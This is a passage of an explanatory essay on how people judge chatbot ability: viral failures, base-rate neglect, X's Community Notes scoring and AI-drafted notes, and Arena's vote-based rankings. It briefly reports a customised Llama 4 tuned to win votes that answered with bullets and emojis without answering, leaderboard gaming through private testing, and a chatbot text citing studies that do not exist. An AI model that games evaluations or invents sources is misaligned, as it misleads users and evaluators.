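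They then trained a small language model on the judgments to predict when people would change their minds. The average predicted chance of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For instance, a right answer to a basic question about colours did little to change the predicted expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer made a change more likely. This fits the appeal of the strawberry test. People aren't impressed when a chatbot can count to three, but a failure seems like evidence about how it would do on anything harder.

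The same habit can make a better model less useful. In an example adapted from the paper, a narrow model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. A broad model can also do advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. The broad model is at least as good on every question. But a user who has seen it do advanced calculus will probably trust it with basic calculus too, and if the three kinds of question come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user of the narrow model trusts it only with arithmetic and gets no wrong answers.

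Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. They gave each answer a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the importance of distrusting wrong answers compared with trusting right ones. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. Someone who relies on a model whenever they are more than 50% confident has an α of 1. Someone who needs to be 99% confident, perhaps because the question is medical, has an α of 99. Four of the eight models scored as follows:

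| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, matched people's beliefs best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot. Its successes had raised expectations for questions that it then got wrong. The reversal is small, however. The top and bottom scores in the last column differ by only 0.013, the calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the small model predicted the beliefs rather than people stating them. The example of the two calculus models shows that the effect is possible. The measurements are weaker evidence that it was common, even in 2024, and all of these models are now obsolete.

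### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

When the subject is a person, it is sensible to judge ability from one wrong answer to an easy question. Suppose a strong student fails an easy question 1% of the time and a weak student fails it 20% of the time. A failure is then 20 times as likely to come from the weak student. Now suppose the strong student fails a hard question 50% of the time and the weak student fails it 90% of the time. A failure on that question is only 1.8 times as likely to come from the weak student, so it is much less informative.

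Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, tested whether people apply this reasoning to ChatGPT and whether it works. They collected 414 questions from an international school mathematics test and measured how hard people found each one. ChatGPT got 82% right and the human participants 67%. But ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to this difficulty, so it was about as likely to fail a question that nearly everyone could answer as one that stumped most people.

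The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results were nearly right about its overall score, guessing 80% on average. But they expected it to do better on questions that people find easy and worse on those that people find hard, so their guesses were almost useless for telling which questions it would get right. The guesses explained 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results, while a separate group's guesses about human test-takers explained 39%. After seeing ChatGPT get a question wrong, people lowered their expectations more if the question was easy for humans, just as they did when judging a person.

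This habit is older than chatbots. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research from 2006 in which people distrusted a detection system, and underestimated its reliability, when it missed things that looked obvious to them. The habit can also persist despite contrary evidence. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together even after seeing that they did not. Dreyfuss and Raux later ran a field experiment with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Unhelpful answers reduced users' trust in it more when they were unlike anything a person would have said, even if they were no less helpful than other unhelpful answers.

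Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that ChatGPT's results on one school test in 2024 do not show that AI errors are always unrelated to how hard people find the questions. On some tasks the two may be strongly related, and there a failure on an easy question would be a bad sign. A reader of a viral post usually cannot tell which kind of task it shows.

### Stories against statistics

Readers would rely less on such guesses if the post included a base rate, such as how often the model fails at easy questions in general. But people often give base rates too little weight even when they have them. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect and usually illustrate it with a problem that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky devised in the 1970s. A taxi hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness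 identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the taxi was blue?

Most people say 80%. In 100 such accidents, with taxis involved in proportion to their numbers, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue taxis blue, but would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. So only 12 of the 29 taxis the witness calls blue, or 41%, are actually blue. The witness's statement is good evidence, since it raises the probability that the taxi was blue from 15% to 41%, but green is still more likely.

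A viral failure is much weaker evidence against a chatbot than the same failure in a fair test, because the reader did not choose the question. Suppose half of all chatbots are good and fail 3% of easy questions, while the other half are poor and fail 30%. Someone who picks an easy question at random and sees a chatbot fail it should be about 91% sure that the chatbot is poor, since 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.03) ≈ 0.91. But if a thousand people each ask the same chatbot an easy question and one of them posts a failure, a reader who sees the post should still think the chatbot is about as likely to be good as poor. Even a good chatbot would fail about 30 of those questions, so there would be a failure to post either way.

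Statistics sometimes persuade people more than stories do. Allen and Preiss combined 15 investigations in 1997 and found that messages with statistical evidence were slightly more persuasive than messages with examples. The correlation was 0.101, which is roughly what one would see if statistics persuaded 55 people in 100 and examples persuaded 45. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined 61 papers and found that the relative influence of anecdotes and statistics depends on emotional engagement. Anecdotes had more influence when the threat was severe, or when the issue concerned health or the reader personally, while statistics had more influence when less was at stake.

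By that rule, someone with good figures should be able to win an argument about the strawberry question, but perhaps not one about an AI that threatens people. A newer meta-analysis, on a subject where threats are common, had mixed results. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that stories made people see more risk and intend to do more about it, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on how the message presented them. All three analyses measure persuasion, not whether the people who changed their minds ended up closer to the truth.

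Presentation can make statistics easier to use. Psychologists have tested many times whether it helps to count out cases, such as 100 accidents, instead of multiplying percentages. In a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, about 4% of people solved problems like the one about the taxi when they got percentages and about 24% did when they got counts, a large improvement that still left three quarters failing. Choi and colleagues found that statistics changed attitudes more when the message tied them to the reader's own area. A chatbot's equivalent might be "it gets about 3 of every 100 questions like yours wrong", but few developers could say this today because they would have to know which questions count as "like yours".

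### What one failure does prove

One genuine failure is enough to refute a claim such as "this system never gets easy questions wrong". The "blueberry" post came close to refuting OpenAI's marketing this way. The slogan "a PhD-level expert in anything" sounds like a promise that GPT-5 can be trusted with simple questions, and Healy showed that it could not be. But the slogan was too vague to refute outright, since experts make mistakes too, and Healy joked that he had met PhDs who defended their errors as stubbornly as GPT-5 did. Even so, this one example mattered to anyone planning to let the model work unsupervised.

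Researchers can also use anecdotes to design tests. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose which basic skills to test in *Humanity's First Exam* by looking at widely shared posts about elementary mistakes by leading models. The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, then wrote new questions. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family are close variations on one problem. Most of the questions are secret so that developers cannot tune their models to them (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Viral questions are public, so a model may correctly count the r's in "strawberry" because its developer trained it on that question.

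The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then gave credit for a family of questions only if the model was consistently right across its variations and across repeated attempts. By that standard, the same five averaged 86%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. The weakest of the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main comparison scored 18.6%. Yet the top five passed every family when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to solve all of these problems but did not always do so.

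A sceptic can correctly quote the 86% and a defender the 100%, but neither figure is a rate for everyday use. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person, a requirement they called "shock value". In effect, the test fairly measures how often models fail at the kind of question people like to post. Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects in a picture or misjudging where they are, made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letter puzzles are no longer typical.

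## Community Notes: fact-checking by a crowd

X, formerly Twitter, uses Community Notes to add corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers' ratings determine which ones the public sees. Twitter started the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar ones. If someone sees a post about a chatbot's blunder and can't test the chatbot themselves, a note could provide that check.

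### How X publishes a note

To join Community Notes, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent violations of X's rules, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026). New members can only rate notes. They can write notes once their ratings have helped decide the verdict on five notes, according to *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025). A note is usually one or two sentences with a link to a source. Raters mark it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X counts as 1, 0.5 or 0.

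X does not simply publish the notes with the highest share of helpful votes, because a large group with one political view could then publish whatever it liked. Instead, it looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful, an approach known as bridging. To find them, its software predicts every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i<sub>u</sub> + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>u</sub> × f<sub>n</sub>

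Here μ is the overall mean, i<sub>u</sub> is how lenient the rater is, and i<sub>n</sub> is the quality of the note. The last two terms, f<sub>u</sub> and f<sub>n</sub>, place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints with zero in the middle. Their product raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software finds the values that best reproduce the actual ratings, without being given anyone's politics, and the resulting line follows the division between left and right fairly closely.

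Publication depends mainly on a note's quality, i<sub>n</sub>, which is the support that remains after leniency and viewpoint have explained as much as they can. Under the current rule, as described in *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note's quality must be at least 0.40, its viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks, such as having enough more helpful than unhelpful ratings. X recalculates the scores every hour and usually locks a note's status two weeks after it is written. Notes can also be published by other routes, including a scoring model that X added in November 2025 for notes with fewer ratings.

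Suppose 100 people rate each of two notes, and 80 find each one helpful. Suppose also that the two political camps are at +1 and −1 on the line, and that μ and i<sub>u</sub> add up to 0.3 for everyone. Note A has 50 raters from each camp, and 40 from each camp find it helpful. The average rating is 0.8 in both camps, so viewpoint explains none of the variation in ratings, and the note's quality is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

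Note B also has 80 supporters, but they all belong to the +1 camp, and the 20 people who reject it all belong to the −1 camp. The formula now has to predict a rating of 1 for one camp and 0 for the other:

0.3 + i<sub>n</sub> + f<sub>n</sub> = 1

0.3 + i<sub>n</sub> − f<sub>n</sub> = 0

The solution is a viewpoint of 0.5 and a quality of only 0.2. X would publish note A but not note B, although they would have tied in a simple vote.

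The software also pulls the quality score towards zero when a note has few ratings, so that a handful of enthusiasts can't get it published. Laprevotte calculates that this has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that add nothing to its score. If k people have rated note A, its score is about 0.5 × k / (k + 9). With 100 ratings the score is 0.46, which is above the 0.40 needed for publication. With 20 it is 0.34, which is too low for publication even if the raters like the note just as much. The note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. Note B would never reach it, however many more people from the same camp voted for it.

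### Can a crowd judge accuracy?

Two camps can agree and both be wrong. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested how well ordinary people judge the news. Facebook supplied 207 articles selected by its software, which favored those that were widely shared, likely to be false, or about politics or health. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the laypeople's ratings within small, politically balanced groups.

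The three professional fact-checkers often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Groups of eight lay people who could see the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than the correlation among the fact-checkers themselves. With groups of 22, the correlation rose to 0.66.

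This is the main evidence that a small crowd can match professional fact-checkers, but the comparison slightly favors the crowd, because its ratings were compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than the ratings of any one of them. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with those of each of the three, their correlation with the average would be about 0.72, so even 22 lay people did somewhat worse than one more professional would have. The result is still impressive, given that the lay people had read only a few lines.

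The groups did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. When the researchers used groups of 26 to sort articles into true and not true, the result matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict 83% of the time if the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% if they were not. The experiment also differed importantly from Community Notes because the researchers assigned articles to people at random, whereas volunteers on X choose what to rate.

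Evidence from X itself on the notes that people see is also fairly positive. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) reports that people trust a note more than a bare label that calls a post misleading, mainly because the note explains what is wrong. *Trust the crowd* found that fact-checks by a crowd reduced confidence in misinformation as effectively as those by experts.

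Notes also slow the spread of the posts they correct. Wack and colleagues cite an estimate that a note cuts reposts by 46% and likes by 44% over the next 48 hours, compared with what would probably have happened without it. This doesn't include reposts and likes the post had already gained. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut later reposts by about half, while those that took more than 47 hours had little effect. The average helpful note takes 26 hours to appear. By then most people who will ever see the post have probably seen it, which may be why one study that Laprevotte cites found only a limited effect on misleading posts as a whole.

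### Why most notes never appear

Between November 2025 and August 2026, volunteers and AI programs wrote 857,256 notes, and X published 91,670 of them, or about 11%, by Laprevotte's count. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* gives an early figure of 6% for Meta's version.

Raters had rejected few of the others. In data from January 2025, *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 4% of all notes as "not helpful" and 88% as still needing more ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 waiting notes that had failed only on the quality score. A third of them had strong enough support but too few ratings, like note A with its 20 raters. Many were unlikely to get more, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

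A post without a note has therefore usually not passed any check. Allen and colleagues warn that people can take the absence of a warning as a sign that someone has verified the claim.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) tracked 43,782 notes that X displayed between November 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30% later lost their helpful status and disappeared. Once a note was visible, people whose views differed from its author's gave it more negative ratings. X now waits briefly before displaying a newly approved note, partly to gather more ratings, so the share that disappears may now be lower.

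Claims that are hard to check are less likely to get a published note than easy ones. Wack and colleagues collected 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note, and asked 382 people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. Of the posts that people thought easiest to check, 9.3% got a published note, compared with 5.0% of the hardest. Volunteers wrote notes for the hard ones just as often, but fewer people rated them. Those who did were not significantly more negative, so the lower publication rate was due more to a lack of effort than to disagreement.

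Posts that were both hard to check and believable did worst, at 4.6%, although these are the ones most likely to fool people. Only two people judged each post, and they agreed very little about its difficulty, so the score for any single post is unreliable. But random disagreement would normally hide a pattern like this one rather than create it.

Nudo and colleagues found that 20% of Community Notes raters had given about 80% of the ratings, and that the most active tenth were considerably more partisan than the rest. When they removed the ten most active of roughly 1.3 million raters in a simulation, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status. Ten people leaving now could not undo that many, because the simulation reopened old notes that X had already locked, but the result shows how many decisions had been close enough for a few votes to matter. Selvam and colleagues,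 who included X staff, showed in simulations that small groups could also manipulate the result on purpose. X has since added defences.

Volunteers also draw on the professional fact-checkers they were supposed to supplement or replace. Stewart and colleagues cite research finding that at least 5% of English notes, and 7% of the published ones, linked to a professional fact-checker. They call this reliance minimal, but notes that cited professional fact-checkers were published more often. In another study they cite, X published 12% of these notes, compared with 8.3% of all notes. In January 2025, Meta, then one of fact-checkers' two largest sources of income, announced that it would end its partnership with them in the United States. Volunteers on other platforms may therefore have fewer professional checks to cite.

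### Notes written by AI

Since mid-2025, X has let outside developers submit notes written by their AI programs. In February 2026 it added collaborative notes, in which Grok, the language model made by X's sister company xAI, drafts a note after an experienced volunteer flags a post. Other volunteers rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok may then revise it. In both cases, human ratings still determine which notes X publishes.

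*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes that X had produced by 5 May 2026. About 40% of the suggestions people made disputed a factual claim, and 21% were about whether the post needed a note at all. Almost half contained nothing that anyone could verify. New versions incorporated 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source, but only 4% of those that objected to the use of AI and 1% of those that expressed a moral or personal opinion.

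This feedback improved the notes in raters' judgment. Final versions scored higher on average than first drafts, although scores often fell at some point during revision. Suggestions that challenged a claim helped most. Revisions that adopted one gained about 0.085 more on the quality score than revisions that did not. X normally requires a score of 0.40. Suggestions from highly partisan raters were associated with smaller gains. Both results come from only 285 revisions, and other differences between those revisions may partly explain both results.

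Despite these improvements, collaborative notes rarely reached the public:

| Who wrote the note | Share rated helpful | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.0% | 23 |
| AI programs | 14.1% | 12 |
| Grok with volunteers' suggestions | 1.8% | 5 |

The higher figure for AI programs does not prove that they write better notes than people do, because they may choose easier posts. Collaborative notes mostly went to different posts, since 76.5% of the posts that received one had no other kind of note. The main problem for collaborative notes was a shortage of raters. X needs at least five ratings before it can score a note, and half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even when De and colleagues counted everyone who had rated any version. Notes also lost raters when they were revised, since only 41% of those who had rated a first version came back to rate the second.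 AI can supply almost unlimited drafts, but Community Notes already had enough drafts and needed more raters.

### Would it work for claims about AI?

The closest available figures come from *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which sorted notes by keyword in data from June 2026. It found 42,665 notes about AI and technology, of which X had published 21.7%, twice the overall rate of 10.85%. But the keywords included "deepfake", and the word "AI" alone was enough to put a note in this group. Many of these notes probably pointed out that a picture or video was AI-generated, which is a claim about its origin, not about what a model can do. The figures do not separate out capability claims, so they cannot show how well Community Notes handles them.

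Notes are probably most useful when the dispute is about provenance or missing context. A one-sentence note would have been enough to explain that the chatbot in the viral "seventeen" video was not running on GPT-6, or that BridgeMind's two tests of Claude used different sets of tasks. Notes can also work well against faked screenshots, if someone can find the original. These corrections can link to a source, and people who disagree about AI in general can still accept them.

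A note can also refute the claim that no AI system can do a certain task by linking to one genuine example. A good note about how often a system succeeds is much harder to write, because someone first has to run a fair test and publish the result. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a study in which a link to an outside source multiplied the odds of a helpful rating by 2.3. For claims about capability, though, the best-informed source is often the company whose product is in dispute.

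The argument over Claude Code in April 2026 shows how a note could be locked before the facts are confirmed. If someone had shared Stella Laurenzo's analysis on X on 2 April, the day she posted it, and a volunteer had written a note that day, X would normally have locked the note on 16 April, a week before Anthropic confirmed that something had gone wrong. Before that confirmation, the most authoritative source for a correction was Anthropic's reply, which rejected her main conclusion, so a note that relied on it would have misled readers even if it cited the reply accurately.

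New versions of a model cause a similar problem. A note that says a model cannot do something may be right when raters approve it but wrong after the next release. By then, X has usually locked the note. Notes that say a model has done something are safer, because a later version cannot make them false.

The accuracy that Allen and colleagues found is also unlikely to carry over to disputes about what AI can do. Averaging does not correct a mistake that most people share. Dreyfuss and Raux found, for example, that people expect ChatGPT to struggle with the questions that people find hard. A politically balanced crowd would probably make that mistake too, because that mistake has little to do with politics.

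Raters could test the model themselves instead of relying on such guesses. But a fair test takes work, and Wack and colleagues found that raters already avoid claims that look hard to check. People who vote on Arena at least see the two answers they are comparing, while someone who rates a note may see only a post about what a model did.

Finally, X's formula protects against one-sided notes only when it can detect the sides. People may divide over AI by whether they trust the companies that make it, and this division need not follow party lines. Suppose a note dismisses a company's safety warning as advertising, and 80 people who distrust AI companies mark it as helpful while 20 who trust them do not. If both groups are split evenly between left and right, 40 of the 50 raters in each political camp support the note, the same votes as for note A. X would publish the note as a point of agreement,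 although it is as one-sided as note B.

There is some evidence that such divisions exist. Andreou and Sirivianos found that notes about AI and technology split raters much less along the main political line than notes about elections did. Across all topics, adding a second line of disagreement improved their predictions of ratings. They interpret this second line as trust in institutions, though they didn't measure trust directly.

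X seldom publishes notes that divide people along this second line. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and caused little political disagreement. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused the least disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But enough objectors evidently rate such notes to keep most of them below the threshold, whereas X published the note about the safety warning because only 20 people objected. If opinion about a capability claim depends on how far people trust AI companies, X will most likely publish no note.

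## Arena: ranking models by public vote

Arena, the website whose votes suggested that people's standards for chatbots had risen, lets anyone compare AI models for free. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the names, and it combines everyone's votes into a public ranking. Voters judge answers to their own questions, unlike raters on Community Notes.

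Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in 2026. By the middle of that year Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, partly because people can use the site to chat with a single model. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its revenue has passed $100 million a year, which *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to a paid evaluation service. The service's intended customers include AI developers, so Arena has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it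 ranks.

### How votes become scores

Arena can't simply count wins, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Instead it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Each AI model gets a score, R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>B</sub> − R<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

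If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10<sup>−0.25</sup> is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the comparisons. With a 200-point lead, A should win 76%, and with a 10-point lead only 51.4%. Arena's software looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

The formula can rank two models that voters have never compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. This assumes that one number can describe each model's strength. If A is better at programming and C at poetry, the result depends on what people ask, which is one reason Arena also publishes separate rankings for different kinds of work.

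The site originally used Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores after every game. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that this kind of running score never settles on a player's true strength, even if that strength is constant. A calculation that uses all the votes at once does settle on it.

Small leads can easily be luck. Arena waits until a model has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before listing it. If a model wins about half of 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, or roughly 22 points on Arena's scale. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have alongside its position in the list. Readers who look only at which model is first miss this range. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which removing a handful of votes could change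 the top-ranked model.

The scores also measure only which answer people prefer, so a model can rank first with answers that nobody thinks are good. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of 220 points. Yet voters called both answers bad in 20.6% of all comparisons in August 2024, slightly more than the 19.4% in May 2023. Their standards had risen about as fast as the models had improved, so the share of bad answers alone would have shown no progress.

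### What hiding the names corrects

People who have read that one company's models are the best may judge its answers more favorably. Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so voters can't favor or penalize a model because of its reputation or the company that made it.

An experiment with students in China suggests that beliefs about AI affect how people judge its reasoning. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave 129 students two texts on the same subject, one by a chatbot and one by a student, and asked them to score the reasoning in each from 1 to 5. The researchers did not say which was which, but about nine in ten participants guessed correctly. The human text scored higher, 4.20 to 3.56 among students with no preparation and 3.78 to 3.46 among those who had just heard a lecture on logical argument. Participants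 tended to praise the strengths of the text they preferred and overlook its faults.

The researchers then repeated the test with 233 volunteers, who also answered questions about AI writing. People's preferences between the texts were more closely related to their views of AI's logic than to their views of its style or creativity. Cun and colleagues conclude that people who think AI reasons badly give its reasoning lower scores. However, the volunteers gave their opinions and scores in the same questionnaire, so reading the texts may have shaped their opinions. The paper's averages, as labelled, also show the opposite, with a lower opinion of AI's logic among those who preferred the AI text. Two labels may have been swapped, but the study is weak evidence until that is clear.

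The finding that the students could spot the AI text is more reliable, and it shows a limit of blind voting. Both answers on Arena come from AI, so a general dislike of AI should not favor either. But a regular user of one chatbot may recognise its style and vote for it even though the vote is blind.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters can also prefer an answer for the way it looks. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, measured this in *Does style matter?* (2024). It added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation, treating length almost like another competitor with its own score. For each pair of answers, it divided the difference in length by the combined length, so a 20-word difference counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40. It did the same for headings, lists and bold text.

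Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249. If one unit is one standard deviation of the difference in length, the longer of two otherwise equal answers should win 1/(1 + e<sup>−0.249</sup>), or about 56%, of the time, equivalent to a rating lead of about 43 points. The coefficients for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, which would each change the win rate by less than one percentage point. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

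The adjustment changed the ranking considerably. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and xAI's Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top model stayed first. Some answers are better because they are long, so the adjusted ranking is not necessarily the right one. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step. Subtracting the effect of length also removes some of the credit for the explanation.

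In April 2025 the site extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used an AI model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, as often as a model with a 100-point lead would. Most of that gap probably had causes other than tone, such as better models also sounding more cheerful. With controls for length, formatting and which models were competing, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

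There is less evidence that flattery wins votes than that friendliness does. In an analysis on a personal blog, ascl1u found no significant relation between a flattery score and winning. Style features alone explained only about 4% of the variation in votes, which leaves plenty of room for quality to matter. But at the top of the ranking, where models are close together, a small advantage in style can decide the order.

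### Meta's Llama 4

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the site in early April 2025. Users were puzzled because the model they tried seemed no better than others ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released.

The site confirmed this within days, saying that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules. When someone asked the customised version what time it was, it gave several bulleted options with bold text and emojis but did not answer the question, according to Surge AI, a company that sells training data. The model dropped in the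 ranking when the site adjusted for style and tone.

Voters had judged a model that the public could not use, and more votes would not have revealed this. People discovered the mismatch by trying the released version themselves, even though one person's impression is usually much weaker evidence than thousands of blind votes.

### The "Leaderboard Illusion" dispute

Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that the problem went well beyond Meta. They had examined about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they had begun to investigate after noticing that one of their own models appeared less often than its rivals. Arena replied point by point:

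| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing | Meta tested 27 unnamed versions in the run-up to Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025. Companies did not have to publish the scores. | Any developer may do this if there is capacity, and the policy has been public since March 2024. |
| Effect on scores | In a simulation, testing 10 versions and keeping the best added about 100 points. | The gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and new votes remove it. |
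| Access to data | OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. | Open models account for 40.9%. |
| Training on the data | More training data from the site raised a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so it shows nothing about human votes. |
| Retired models | The site had stopped showing 205 models without notice, but listed only 47 as retired. | It would mark retired models clearly. |

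The two sides' figures on access to data are closer than they look. Arena was answering a figure of 8.8% for open-source models. That figure left out "open-weight" models, which anyone can download but whose developers don't publish everything used to make them. In the paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%. Their combined share, 38.6%, is close to Arena's 40.9%. But Arena's total does not show that access was equal, because by the paper's estimates OpenAI and Google together received 39.6%, about as much as all the open models combined.

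Arena was right that the 100-point figure for private testing is not very informative. The figure depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume, and elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. Luck alone has a smaller effect. If a company tests 27 identical copies with 1,000 votes each, the best score will be about 22 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes each, the error falls to about 13 points. The error disappears once enough new people have voted on the chosen copy.

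Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena pointed out that this gap is within the margin of error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena sees nothing wrong with a company using such results to pick its best version.

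But "best" means best at winning votes. Private testing helps everyone if a version wins because it is more accurate, but if it wins because its answers are longer and more cheerful, new votes will confirm the advantage, since the new voters have the same tastes. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address this incentive to game the ranking. The experiment with training data suggests that the concern is justified. Arena's objection to ArenaHard is fair, although the paper puts the test's correlation with the site's ranking at 98.6%. The model's limited gains on other tasks after the same training are more telling, because they show that it had mostly learned to do well on questions like Arena's.

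Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score from private testing counts as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. These rules address the problem with Llama 4. But companies may still test several versions and keep the losing scores private, which Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to forbid. Arena also still gives developers conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

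### When voters cannot check the answer

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper by the site's founders, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. Surge AI later checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred an answer that misquoted *The Wizard of Oz*. Both groups had a stake in the results they reported, since the founders built the site and Surge sells an alternative to public votes. Models had also improved a great deal by the time of Surge's check, which makes errors harder to spot.

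Studies outside Arena also suggest that people forgive factual errors too easily. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges considerably better at assessing facts, but did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings. Asking people to pay attention to accuracy evidently isn't enough if they don't know the facts or won't look them up. In Cun and colleagues' experiment, students who preferred the AI text praised its evidence, even though it cited studies that did not exist.

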